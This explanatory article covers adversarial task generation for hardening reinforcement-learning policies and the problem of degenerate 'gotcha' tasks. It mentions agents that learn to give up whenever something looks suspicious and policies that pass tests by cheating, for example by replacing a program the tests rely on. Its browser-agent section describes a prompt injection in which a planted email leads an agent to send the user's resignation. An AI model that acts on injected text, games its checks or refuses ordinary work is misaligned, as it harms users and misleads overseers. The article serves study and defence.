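# Adversarial task generation for hardening reinforcement learning policies, and the problem of degenerate "gotcha" tasks

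## Policies, tasks and generators

Adversarial task generation is a method of training machine-learning systems in which one program, the generator, looks for tasks that a second program fails, and the second program then trains on them. In reinforcement learning, the second program is called a policy. It maps observations to actions, improves by trial and error, and is now usually a neural network. It might steer a simulated robot or car, or it might be a language model that repairs software. Developers use the method because policies tend to fail in situations missing from their training, and nobody can list all of those situations beforehand. Hardening means training a policy on failures that a search has found, so that it fails less often under later search or in rare conditions.

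If the generator earns reward whenever the policy fails, it earns as much for an unsolvable maze as for a hard one, and as much for a sensible question with the wrong answer in the key. A degenerate task (informally, a "gotcha") is one that the policy fails because of this kind of defect, rather than because it lacks a skill that matters on the target tasks, those it will face after training. Developers want transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that the generator did not produce, and practice on an unsolvable maze is unlikely to produce it.

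### Reinforcement learning

An agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, which may show only part of the situation, and its policy selects an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which is just a number. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course, calls one such sequence of states and actions a trajectory, and notes that "episode" and "rollout" mean the same thing. The rewards of an episode add up to its return. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

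$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode that the policy produces and $R(\tau)$ is its return. Many set-ups also shrink each reward by a discount factor for every step that passes before it arrives. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example: with a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so quicker solutions score slightly higher.

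How does the policy get better? The most common answer in this field is the policy gradient. Let the policy try, see which attempts scored well, and adjust the network so that the actions in those attempts become more probable and the actions in poor attempts less so; OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* gives this as the key idea of the whole family of algorithms. For a task $q$ and an attempt $a$, with $w$ for the weights of the network, the update follows

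$$\nabla J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_w(a \mid q)\big].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_w(a \mid q)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make attempt $a$ more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better the attempt did than a baseline. If the attempt did worse, $\hat{A}$ is negative and the update makes the attempt less likely.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives both the formula above and a widely used recipe for language models, which takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same task. The recipe subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the solve rate $p$ (the fraction of attempts that succeed) is 0.25. Each success then gets an advantage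 of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update from reward. Under this recipe, the policy therefore gets no reward signal from an impossible task, even if the task scores well for a generator that counts failures.

### Tasks with blanks in them

A policy that has mastered a single maze may only have memorised a route, so developers train policies on families of related tasks. Murphy gives the example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode, so the agent has to cope with levels in general.

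Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* with what they call an underspecified environment, which has some of its details left blank. For example, an agent in a grid maze sees only the squares near it and must walk to a goal. The rules of movement and the reward for arriving are fixed, but the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point are free parameters. The set of possible settings for these parameters is $\Theta$, and $\theta$ is one such setting. Filling in the blanks of the environment $\mathcal{M}$ with $\theta$ gives one complete task, $\mathcal{M}_\theta$.

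The standard model needs only a small formal change. Its transition function gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and here it also takes $\theta$ as an input. The parameters can vary during an episode, for example when they represent extra forces on a simulated robot's joints. A generator is any procedure for choosing $\theta$, and it may take the current policy into account. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the generator was a neural network that received the whole grid as input. It placed the agent, then the goal, then one block per step until the maze was complete.

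This definition also applies outside grids. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents in the same terms: the model is the policy, its actions are mostly the text it writes, and its observations include web pages and the output of code. A question with a single answer is a one-step episode. Here the free parameter is the wording of the problem, and a second model, or the same model in a second role, can write it.

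The problem can be a program. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short program and an input, ran the program to get the true output, and asked the model in its other role to predict that output. The problem can also be a theorem. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats a prover as a function from theorems to probability distributions over proofs, and a verifier as a function that takes a theorem and a proof and returns 1 or 0. The paper's "success rate", the probability that the prover's output is a correct proof, is the same as the solve rate.

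A task can also be a bug to fix. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) presents a system in which a language model introduces a bug into a working codebase, and the same model, given different instructions, tries to repair it. Tests that come with the bug determine whether the repair worked. The system can reuse a failed repair as a "higher-order" bug for another attempt.

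A maze generator can produce only mazes, and its worst output is a maze whose goal can't be reached. A model that writes text can produce a program that crashes, a false theorem, or a "bug" that changes nothing. The bug-injection system therefore runs every proposal to confirm that the bug is present and reproducible before any repair begins.

### The loop

All of these systems run the same cycle.

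1. The generator proposes a task: a wall layout, a theorem, a broken codebase.
2. The policy attempts it, usually several times, since a single attempt is a poor estimate of the solve rate.
3. The verifier scores each attempt. In a maze this is trivial (the agent reached the goal or it didn't). In mathematics a proof checker can do it, and in software a set of tests.
4. A learning algorithm updates both sides. The policy learns from its own scores. The generator learns too, often by the same policy-gradient method, with the task as its action and some function of the policy's scores as its reward.

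The third step may be unreliable. *SWE-growth* (2026), which describes a system that also trains software agents on injected bugs, warns that passing tests does not guarantee a correct or secure repair. A measured solve rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, which may include incorrect solutions.

Much of the disagreement between methods is about which function of the policy's scores to use in the fourth step. These scores also change during training, so a task that once earned the generator a high reward may later earn nothing because the policy has learned to solve it.

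### By hand, at random, or by search

Developers can fill in the blanks themselves, without a learned generator. Dennis and colleagues concede that this may be enough for a setting like a game, where the designer has an accurate model of the test conditions or can easily list the important cases. Their contrasting example is a warehouse robot that picks objects out of a bin, where the objects can be arranged or stacked in many ways and nobody knows in advance which arrangements are typical. For language models, supply is also a problem, and *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes good training tasks for software agents as scarce. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed collection of tasks also has a fixed difficulty, so it can be too hard for the policy early in training and too easy later.

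The second option is to draw the parameters at random, which is called domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on the gap between simulated and real camera images. They varied the textures, lights, camera position and clutter on a simulated table, with no attempt at realism, in the hope that the real world would look like one more variation. An object detector trained only on these images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The idea carries over to reinforcement learning policies. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes that version, in which the goal is to find the policy with the best average value across many simulators. Engineers usually first calibrate one simulator against the physical system, so that the random variations around it have a good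 chance of covering reality.

A policy can do very well on average over random mazes and never learn to walk around a wall, because long walls rarely appear in them. If 25 blocks are scattered at random over a grid of 100 squares, the chance that they fill one particular line of eight squares is about six in a million. A straight wall of that length could stand in sixty places, so fewer than one maze in 2,500 will contain one. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) shows this failure in an agent trained on random layouts, which could not find the goal in a simple arrangement of four rooms. On a harder, human-designed maze called Labyrinth, agents with the same kind of training solved none of their trials.

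Search is the third option. Instead of waiting for chance to produce a wall, the generator looks for the setting on which the current policy scores worst,

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, U^{\theta}(\pi),$$

where $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ is the policy's return on task $\theta$. Training against such a generator is minimax training. It finds rare weaknesses that random sampling would miss, but if $\Theta$ contains a maze with an unreachable goal, that maze is a perfectly good solution to the equation.

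### A short history

Designing for the worst case is much older than deep learning. Control engineers, who call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, have long chosen controllers by how well they perform under the worst disturbance in a permitted range. Dennis and colleagues trace this approach from control theory through work in the 2000s on decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities to learned adversaries that disturb a robot while it trains. They also connect it to an old question in decision theory, how to choose when the probabilities are unknown. Random sampling corresponds to Laplace's answer, which is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and minimax training to Abraham Wald's, which is to prepare for the worst one.

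A different line begins with a generator that has to do its own tasks. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one agent two separate policies, "Alice" and "Bob". Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

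$$R_A = c\,\max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -c\,t_B,$$

with $c$ a scaling constant. When Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as whatever remained of the episode after Alice stopped. In an episode of 30 steps, a task that takes Alice 5 steps and defeats Bob therefore earns $20c$, while one that takes Alice 12 steps earns only $6c$. The best task for Alice is the simplest one that Bob cannot yet do. In the repeat version of a deterministic environment the task is also certain to be possible, because Alice has just done it; in the undo version that depends on whether actions are reversible, and a door that locks behind the agent would spoil it. The price of this guarantee is a narrow range of tasks. Alice can only set goals inside an environment that already exists.

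Other generators build the environments themselves. An early one, POET, produced terrain for a simulated two-dimensional walker. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues named the general problem unsupervised environment design and proposed PAIRED, which rewards the generator for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own, rather than simply for the policy's failure. By the following year, Jaques and Dennis had reported an extension from mazes to web pages, with a generator that built increasingly crowded sites for an agent to navigate.

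Many language models that write their own training tasks appeared in 2025. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes one of the first, Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, whose generator is designed to produce conjectures that are "barely provable" for the current prover. The program-writing and bug-injecting systems followed within the year, and more software agents of this kind appeared in 2026. Yang and colleagues see this as a general shift from human-written to model-generated tasks, but they say the generated tasks help only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant.

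### Names for the same parts

Because these lines of work grew up separately, they use different words for the same things.

| Work | Generator | Policy | Task | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Alice | Bob | self-play task | check that Bob reached the target state |
| Dennis and colleagues | environment adversary | protagonist | environment | reward function of the simulator |
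| Zhao and colleagues | proposer | solver | task | code executor |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* | conjecturer | prover | theorem | verifier |
| *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* | bug-injection agent | bug-solving agent | bug artifact | tests |

"Environment" sometimes means a single task and sometimes the whole family of tasks, before its free parameters are set. The "antagonist" in PAIRED, despite its name, is a second policy that attempts the same mazes as the first, not the generator.

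## Hardening a policy by training on its failures

Training can raise a policy's average score without fixing its worst failures. Hardening targets those failures, so a better average doesn't prove that it has worked. Failures here include falls, crashes, lost games and goal misgeneralisation, where a policy competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

Unlike hardening, a curriculum aims to make the policy learn faster by ordering tasks by difficulty. Alice's reward for finding the simplest thing that Bob cannot yet do is an example, and it can work well even if some rare failure remains after training. Red-teaming, a term from security work, means deliberately trying to break a system, and it may end with a report of what broke. It becomes part of hardening only if the developers train the policy on the failures. If they add a filter or delay a release instead,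 the policy does not change.

### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training maximises expected return over some distribution of tasks. Hardening, in its purest form, maximises the return on the worst task:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; U^{\theta}(\pi).$$

The inner minimum is the generator's search, and the outer maximum is the training that responds to it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tasks. Policy A always solves 999 of them and always fails the last one, while policy B solves each task 97% of the time. A has the better average success rate (0.999 against 0.97), but B has the better worst case (0.97 against 0). Which is preferable depends on how harmful a failure is and on who picks the tasks, since an attacker can make A fail every time by always picking the last one.

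Random sampling is a poor way to find A's weakness. If a policy fails on one random task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Over a million uses, the same policy will fail about ten times. Training on random tasks will occasionally include a task the policy fails, but such tasks are so small a part of the average that fixing them hardly changes the score.

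In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) measured how large the gap between sampling and searching can be. In one of their test games, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past an opponent to a finish line. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp each stopped the runner in less than 1% of games, while an opponent trained against that particular runner stopped it in 86%.

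A search returns the worst task it found, but there may be a worse one, so a policy's score against an adversary is only an upper limit on its true worst-case score. The objective also depends on the set $\Theta$ being well chosen. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier work in this line assumed designers had already tuned the set of allowed variations, so that a policy robust to all of them would also be the best one to deploy.

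### Training in turns

Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for a neural network in a physics simulator. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues approximated it with a second network, the adversary, and trained the two networks in turns.

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the policy trains against it for a set number of updates.
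3. The policy stays fixed while the adversary trains. Its reward is the policy's reward multiplied by −1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the two settle.

If the adversary never changed, the policy could simply learn to cope with its particular habits, which is why the third step is there.

The same alternation works with other kinds of adversary. In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) used it to choose starting positions for a robot arm that has to pull two interlocked objects apart. The adversary moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, earning $-V(s')$ at each one, where $V(s')$ is the policy's estimated return from the new position. The policy then takes over from where the arm ends up. As with Alice's undo tasks, this position is reachable but there may be no way back, so Laux and colleagues had to assume that the arm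 can get from any position to any other. The trained arm beat a baseline when it started from positions outside its training set, though these differed only slightly from the training ones.

Alternating between training the adversary and retraining the policy does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the policy always plays rock, the adversary learns paper. The policy retrains to play scissors, the adversary switches to rock, the policy to paper, and the adversary to scissors. The policy's best reply is then rock, where it started, and it loses to paper again. After each retraining, the policy beats the latest adversary every time. The stable solution is to play each move a third of the time, but a policy that only learns the best reply to the latest adversary never reaches it.

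Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, name such cycles as a major reason why self-play may never reach a stable solution. In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself or a partner that learns alongside it. Czempin and Gleave also describe how the policy may change just enough to be safe from the adversary it has met and then stop improving, while a different adversary can still beat it. Two precautions against the return of old failures are to keep them in the training data and to train against several adversaries at once.

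The two sides can also learn at different speeds. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary in the method of Pinto and colleagues can converge before the policy does, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Pinto and colleagues had already described the extreme case, an adversary so strong that the policy can never do the task. Their answer was to cap the adversary's strength. *Taming the Adversary* proposes to score disturbances by their efficiency instead,

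$$\frac{\sum_t c_t}{\sum_t \lVert d_t \rVert^2},$$

where $c_t$ is the controller's cost at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the force on it. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so brute strength pays only if it more than quadruples the cost.

### Forces on simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues wanted policies that would still work after moving from a simulator to the real world, or from carpet to ice. No one can list everything that might differ, so they treated the differences as unexpected forces. Extra friction, for example, acts much like a push against the direction of motion. A policy that can withstand well-aimed pushes might also work when the floor or body weight was simulated incorrectly.

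Their adversary could push only at points that the researchers had chosen, such as the feet of a two-legged walker or the centre of a pole balanced on a cart, and only up to a set strength. This limit also controls how pessimistic the training is. They started from an objective that averages over the bad cases instead of taking only the very worst,

$$\rho_{\text{RC}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big],$$

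where $\rho$ is the policy's return under one version of the physics and $Q_\alpha$ marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those returns. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean over the worst tenth. In practice they adjusted the available force rather than $\alpha$. An adversary with no strength gives ordinary training, and a stronger one pushes training towards ever worse cases.

For each of five simulated bodies, 50 policies were trained from different random starts, with and without the adversary. The best policies from the two methods differed only modestly without disturbances at test time. Adversarial training raised the top score from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running "half-cheetah" and from 5,418 to 5,854 for the walker. It lowered the top score slightly for a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, and the pole-balancing task was so easy that both methods scored 1,000. The advantage was clearer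 across all 50 starts, where adversarial training had a higher mean score on the four harder tasks.

The researchers also changed the torso's mass and the ground's friction at test time. For most combinations, the hardened hopper and half-cheetah did considerably better than the ordinary ones. The adversary had only applied forces during training and had never altered mass or friction, so this is a modest case of transfer, though within a single simulator. When they froze the finished policies and trained new adversaries against them, the hardened policies again did better, but the new adversaries could push only in the same ways as the old ones.

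The method is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small unmanned aircraft, keeping the same alternation but using a newer learning algorithm.

### Adversarial opponents

In a two-player game, the generator can create tasks by choosing the opponent's behaviour, since each opponent is a different task for the player under test. This gives the generator far more freedom than applying a few capped forces does, and Gleave and colleagues showed how much damage it can do with that freedom.

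"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" froze published policies for four games in a physics simulator and trained an adversary against each one for 20 million time steps. That was less than 3% of the training the published policies had received, which was between 680 million and 1,360 million steps of play against earlier versions of their opponents. In the running game, the adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. A normal opponent, which tried to block the runner, won 47% of the time.

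The researchers tested whether the task was unfair by hiding the opponent's position from the runner. This made the runner worse against normal opponents, as expected, but it won 99% of its games against the adversary. So the game was easy to win, and the runner had lost because seeing the adversary disrupted its behavior. Results were weaker in a sumo game in which falling over means losing. There the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring and beat one policy 88% of the time, but it beat two others only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did.

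The researchers then retrained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%, but the retrained runner could no longer cope with the normal opponent. A second version, trained against both opponents, kept most of its old ability, though the normal opponent's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Finally, the researchers trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had before the retraining, but they did so by tripping the runner up. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because confusing the runner from a distance had apparently stopped working.

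A policy can therefore resist the attacker it met in training and still lose to a fresh attacker, one trained against the finished policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy beats the familiar attacker in every round and loses to every fresh one. A proper test involves freezing the policy, training a new attacker against it (preferably one that did not come from the defence's own training run), and reporting how often the attacker won and how much training it needed. The amount of training matters because a defence that makes attackers train fifty times longer may be worth having even if some attack eventually succeeds. Researchers have not always run this test. Czempin and Gleave mention a 2021 defence that Guo and colleagues evaluated only against attacks aimed at the original policy, not the hardened one.

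Their own study tested this defence in a game of laser tag on a grid. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to beat a policy trained by self-play for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as many to beat a policy trained against a population of 80 opponents. However, the defence used about 80 times as much computing power, and attackers that kept training eventually came out ahead on average. In a simpler pushing game, two opponents were enough to get the full benefit.

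### Go programs

Failures in Go can't be blamed on weak policies, because the best programs play far better than any person. Simulated humanoids, by contrast, played football poorly to begin with. In Go, an attacker can also make only legal moves, and playing robustly shouldn't conflict with playing well.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker steers the game until KataGo has a ring-shaped group of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo's 2022 network, although it loses to amateurs. One of the paper's authors learned to carry out the attack by hand.

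In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, each against fresh attackers. KataGo's developer had already built one of the defences. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games began from hand-written positions with such rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but further training against the defended network brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. A different attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and runs into the rule against repeating a position when it tries to recover.

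The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved network. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the mistakes with rings.

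The table shows how new attacks performed against these defences. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | Attacker trained against it | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (hand-written positions) | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (hand-written positions) | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
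| KataGo, May 2024 (hand-written positions) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave some protection. The separately trained attacker did well against moderate search but almost never won once the program searched eight times as much. Training kept using data from every earlier round, and the final network could still beat all the attackers from those rounds. But it did not learn a general defence against the ring. Every attacker used some version of the ring, with differences in size or in the stones inside it that a human player would barely notice, and learning to handle one version did not prepare the network for the next.

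Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack takes little computing power, but finding all the attacks takes a lot. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. Yet the last attacker used only 26% as much in total as the defended network, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%. For these figures to be consistent, the network's total must include its original training, long before the nine rounds. Their suggestions include faster ways to produce varied attacks, so that the defence can train on many more of them, and programs that keep adapting while someone is trying to learn an exploit.

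### Browser agents

By late 2025 the same loop was part of a consumer product, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The agent's characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Here the policy is the agent, the task is the user's request plus whatever the agent reads along the way, and the attacker controls one piece of that text.

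OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker that is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Before it commits to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times. Real attackers never see the agent's reasoning, so the company's attacker has an advantage over them. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent, after reading a planted email, sent the user's resignation instead.

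OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that succeeded against the current agent, and released one of these versions to all Atlas users. The company also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It gave no figure for how much the retraining reduced successful attacks, and it said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

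In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, in its announcement *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI trained the attacker alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, and each training scenario specified what it could control and what counted as success. The defenders earned reward both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task, because an agent that refuses everything is very hard to hijack but useless. In the accompanying technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

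GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used it to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

The 0.05% figure comes from new test scenarios, but it measures resistance only to the attacker that had supplied the training attacks. The results for older models are closer to a test against a new attacker. OpenAI had used precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and each release was harder to attack than the one before. That training helped, but GPT-Red, a stronger attacker, still broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The announcement includes no result for a new attacker trained against the finished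 GPT-5.6.

A small academic experiment from November 2026 tested hardened agents on attacks they had not been trained on. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes the work, by researchers from KTH in Stockholm, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the copy trained on the larger collection also did worse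 in two of the other three set-ups. The researchers attributed at least part of the gap to repetition, because the training data contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks.

The PIPETTE system rewards the attacker for techniques it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check each action against what the user asked for, because agents hardened in the standard way can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious. On a public set of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could adapt to the finished agent by rewriting their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots.

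## What makes a task degenerate

"Gotcha task" has no agreed technical definition, and researchers use several other terms for roughly the same thing. Dennis and colleagues describe "unsolvable" environments. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a generator rewarded only for hitting the right difficulty often turns to "ill-posed or unsolvable" problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls some generated theorems "degenerate" and "artificially complex". These terms aren't synonyms, since an artificially complex theorem can still have a valid proof and an ill-posed question can be only one line long.

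In all of these cases, though, the policy fails because of a defect in the task, not because it lacks a skill that the target tasks require. A task is degenerate if it causes failure in this way, regardless of what the policy learns from training on it. If "degenerate" meant "useless for training", it would be true by definition that degenerate tasks do not transfer. Defining the term by the defect lets experiments test that claim, which might hold for some defects but not others.

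A rough test of whether a defect alone caused a failure is to repair it, change nothing else and let the policy try again. For example, if a wall seals off the goal in a maze, someone can open a gap in it. If the policy then walks straight to the goal, only the wall was stopping it, but if it still gets lost, the maze is also hard for it.

### Five kinds of defect

Some tasks are impossible. In a maze, walls may enclose the goal. For a language model that proves theorems, an impossible task is usually a false statement. Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 problems from a collection of ordinary mathematics questions that software had translated into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Translation errors can make a statement unprovable, so the researchers used another language model to look for them. It classified about a third of the sample as impossible, leaving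 3,323 problems, though it may have made mistakes.

Other tasks depend on luck or hidden information. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) uses a T-shaped maze with the goal at one of two ends. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one, and it scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Nothing the agent observes depends on where the goal is, so practice can't help. A language model has the same problem if it has to name the employee who deleted a file and the logs don't record who did it.

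A task can also be ambiguous or wrongly graded. A maze might contain two flags, with an instruction to reach "the flag" and a scorer that accepts only the red one. In software, the tests might call a function by a name that the instructions never gave. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a task as faulty if most of five competent developers, given the instructions but not the tests, would write something that the tests reject.

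Defects of this kind are common even in published tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of a public benchmark of 731 software tasks, in which the developers repaired or removed 480 (66%). Some instructions contradicted the tests, and some tests required names or files that the instructions never mentioned. But the 480 also include tasks whose tests missed part of the required change, a serious fault that lets bad solutions pass but doesn't cause any solver to fail.

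Needlessly convoluted tasks have a correct solution and a fair scorer, but they bury the solution in clutter. For example, a grid task might put a wall between the start and a goal right beside it, leaving a single path that winds through all the remaining squares. No turn is difficult, but a policy with a short memory loses its place. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar problem in generated theorems when they based the generator's reward only on the solve rate. Late in training, nearly all its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions had grown to almost ten times the usual length. Length alone does not make a task degenerate, since a model that prepares tax returns has to cope with convoluted tax law.

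Finally, a task may exploit a quirk of the policy that no target task would trigger. For example, a certain pattern of floor tiles might make one neural network walk in circles, though none of the mazes it will face after training has that pattern. Unlike clutter, which would slow down almost any agent, a quirk defeats only one policy or one family of policies. The standard example for language models is counting the letters in "strawberry", which *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes as trivial for people. A model that repairs software may never need to count letters.

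### Bad tasks in practice

People who write tests for language models make many of these mistakes without a generator. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) is a taxonomy of bad tasks published in April 2026 by a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. It is presented as personal opinions from reviewing and has no counts for most of the faults. It is still useful evidence because the benchmark's contributors were trying to write tasks that strong models would fail, which is also what a generator does.

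The taxonomy's category for hidden information is solutions that assume inside knowledge. For example, a task author plants typing errors in some invoices and writes a program that corrects them. The program works because the author knew which errors to expect, and it would have failed on a different set. Bercovich prefers a reference solution that first runs commands to find out what is wrong, as an agent would have to, and then fixes it.

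Some tasks are also graded incorrectly. One test checked that the Pandas software library was installed, although the task didn't require it. Another task required file permissions that let certain users perform certain actions. One set of tests checked whether those users could perform them, but a second set inspected the permission settings directly, so an unusual but correct configuration might have failed.

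Bercovich uses the term "clerical difficulty" for a form of needless convolution in which most of the instructions concern the output format and the agent fails over a formatting detail, such as writing a dollar sign where the tests expected a bare number. Bercovich addresses model quirks in one line, saying that if a task is hard for the best models, it shouldn't be because they can't spell "strawberry".

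The taxonomy also covers tasks that an agent can pass by cheating, such as by replacing a program that the tests rely on. An audit of five public benchmarks found that more than 15% of their tasks had such a loophole. Terminal-Bench's *tb3 contribution call* asks for tasks in which a solution passes "if and only if" it correctly completes the work. Loopholes violate the "only if" condition by letting a cheating policy pass, which is a different fault from degenerate grading, where correct work fails and the "if" condition is violated.

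Bercovich's July follow-up, *Good Benchmarks* (2026), requires a task to have a working solution or a convincing argument that one exists, which is meant to keep out impossible tasks. It also describes how task writers create many bad tasks, by starting with instructions that work and deleting words until the model fails. These tasks look hard but become trivial once someone puts the words back.

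Bercovich recommends two experiments that resemble the repair test. The first is to add a fact that a reviewer thinks is missing but the task's author says any specialist would know. If the task then drops from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew that fact. The second is to tell the agent which method to use. If it then passes, the tests are fair to that method and the difficulty was in choosing it. Both changes make a task easier, so what matters is whether the agent could have worked out the added information from what it had. It could have worked out the method, but it may have had no way to work out the fact.

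### Five mazes

Five small mazes make it easier to compare the ways of rewarding a generator. In each one, the policy scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so its average score equals its solve rate $p$.

| Maze | Layout | Solve rate $p$ | Best achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a route the policy has mastered | 1 | 1 |
| B | a harder route that it finds one time in four | 0.25 | 1 |
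| C | the goal is walled off | 0 | 0 |
| D | the goal is behind one of two identical doors, with one try | 0.5 | 1, but only for someone told the door |
| E | a solvable layout that the policy has never yet solved | 0 | 1 |

Tasks C and D are degenerate, and the others are not. Solve rates are not enough to identify the degenerate tasks. The policy solves D twice as often as B, even though D is degenerate. C has the same solve rate as E, which is hard but not degenerate. Difficulty alone never makes a task degenerate, even when the policy has failed every attempt so far.

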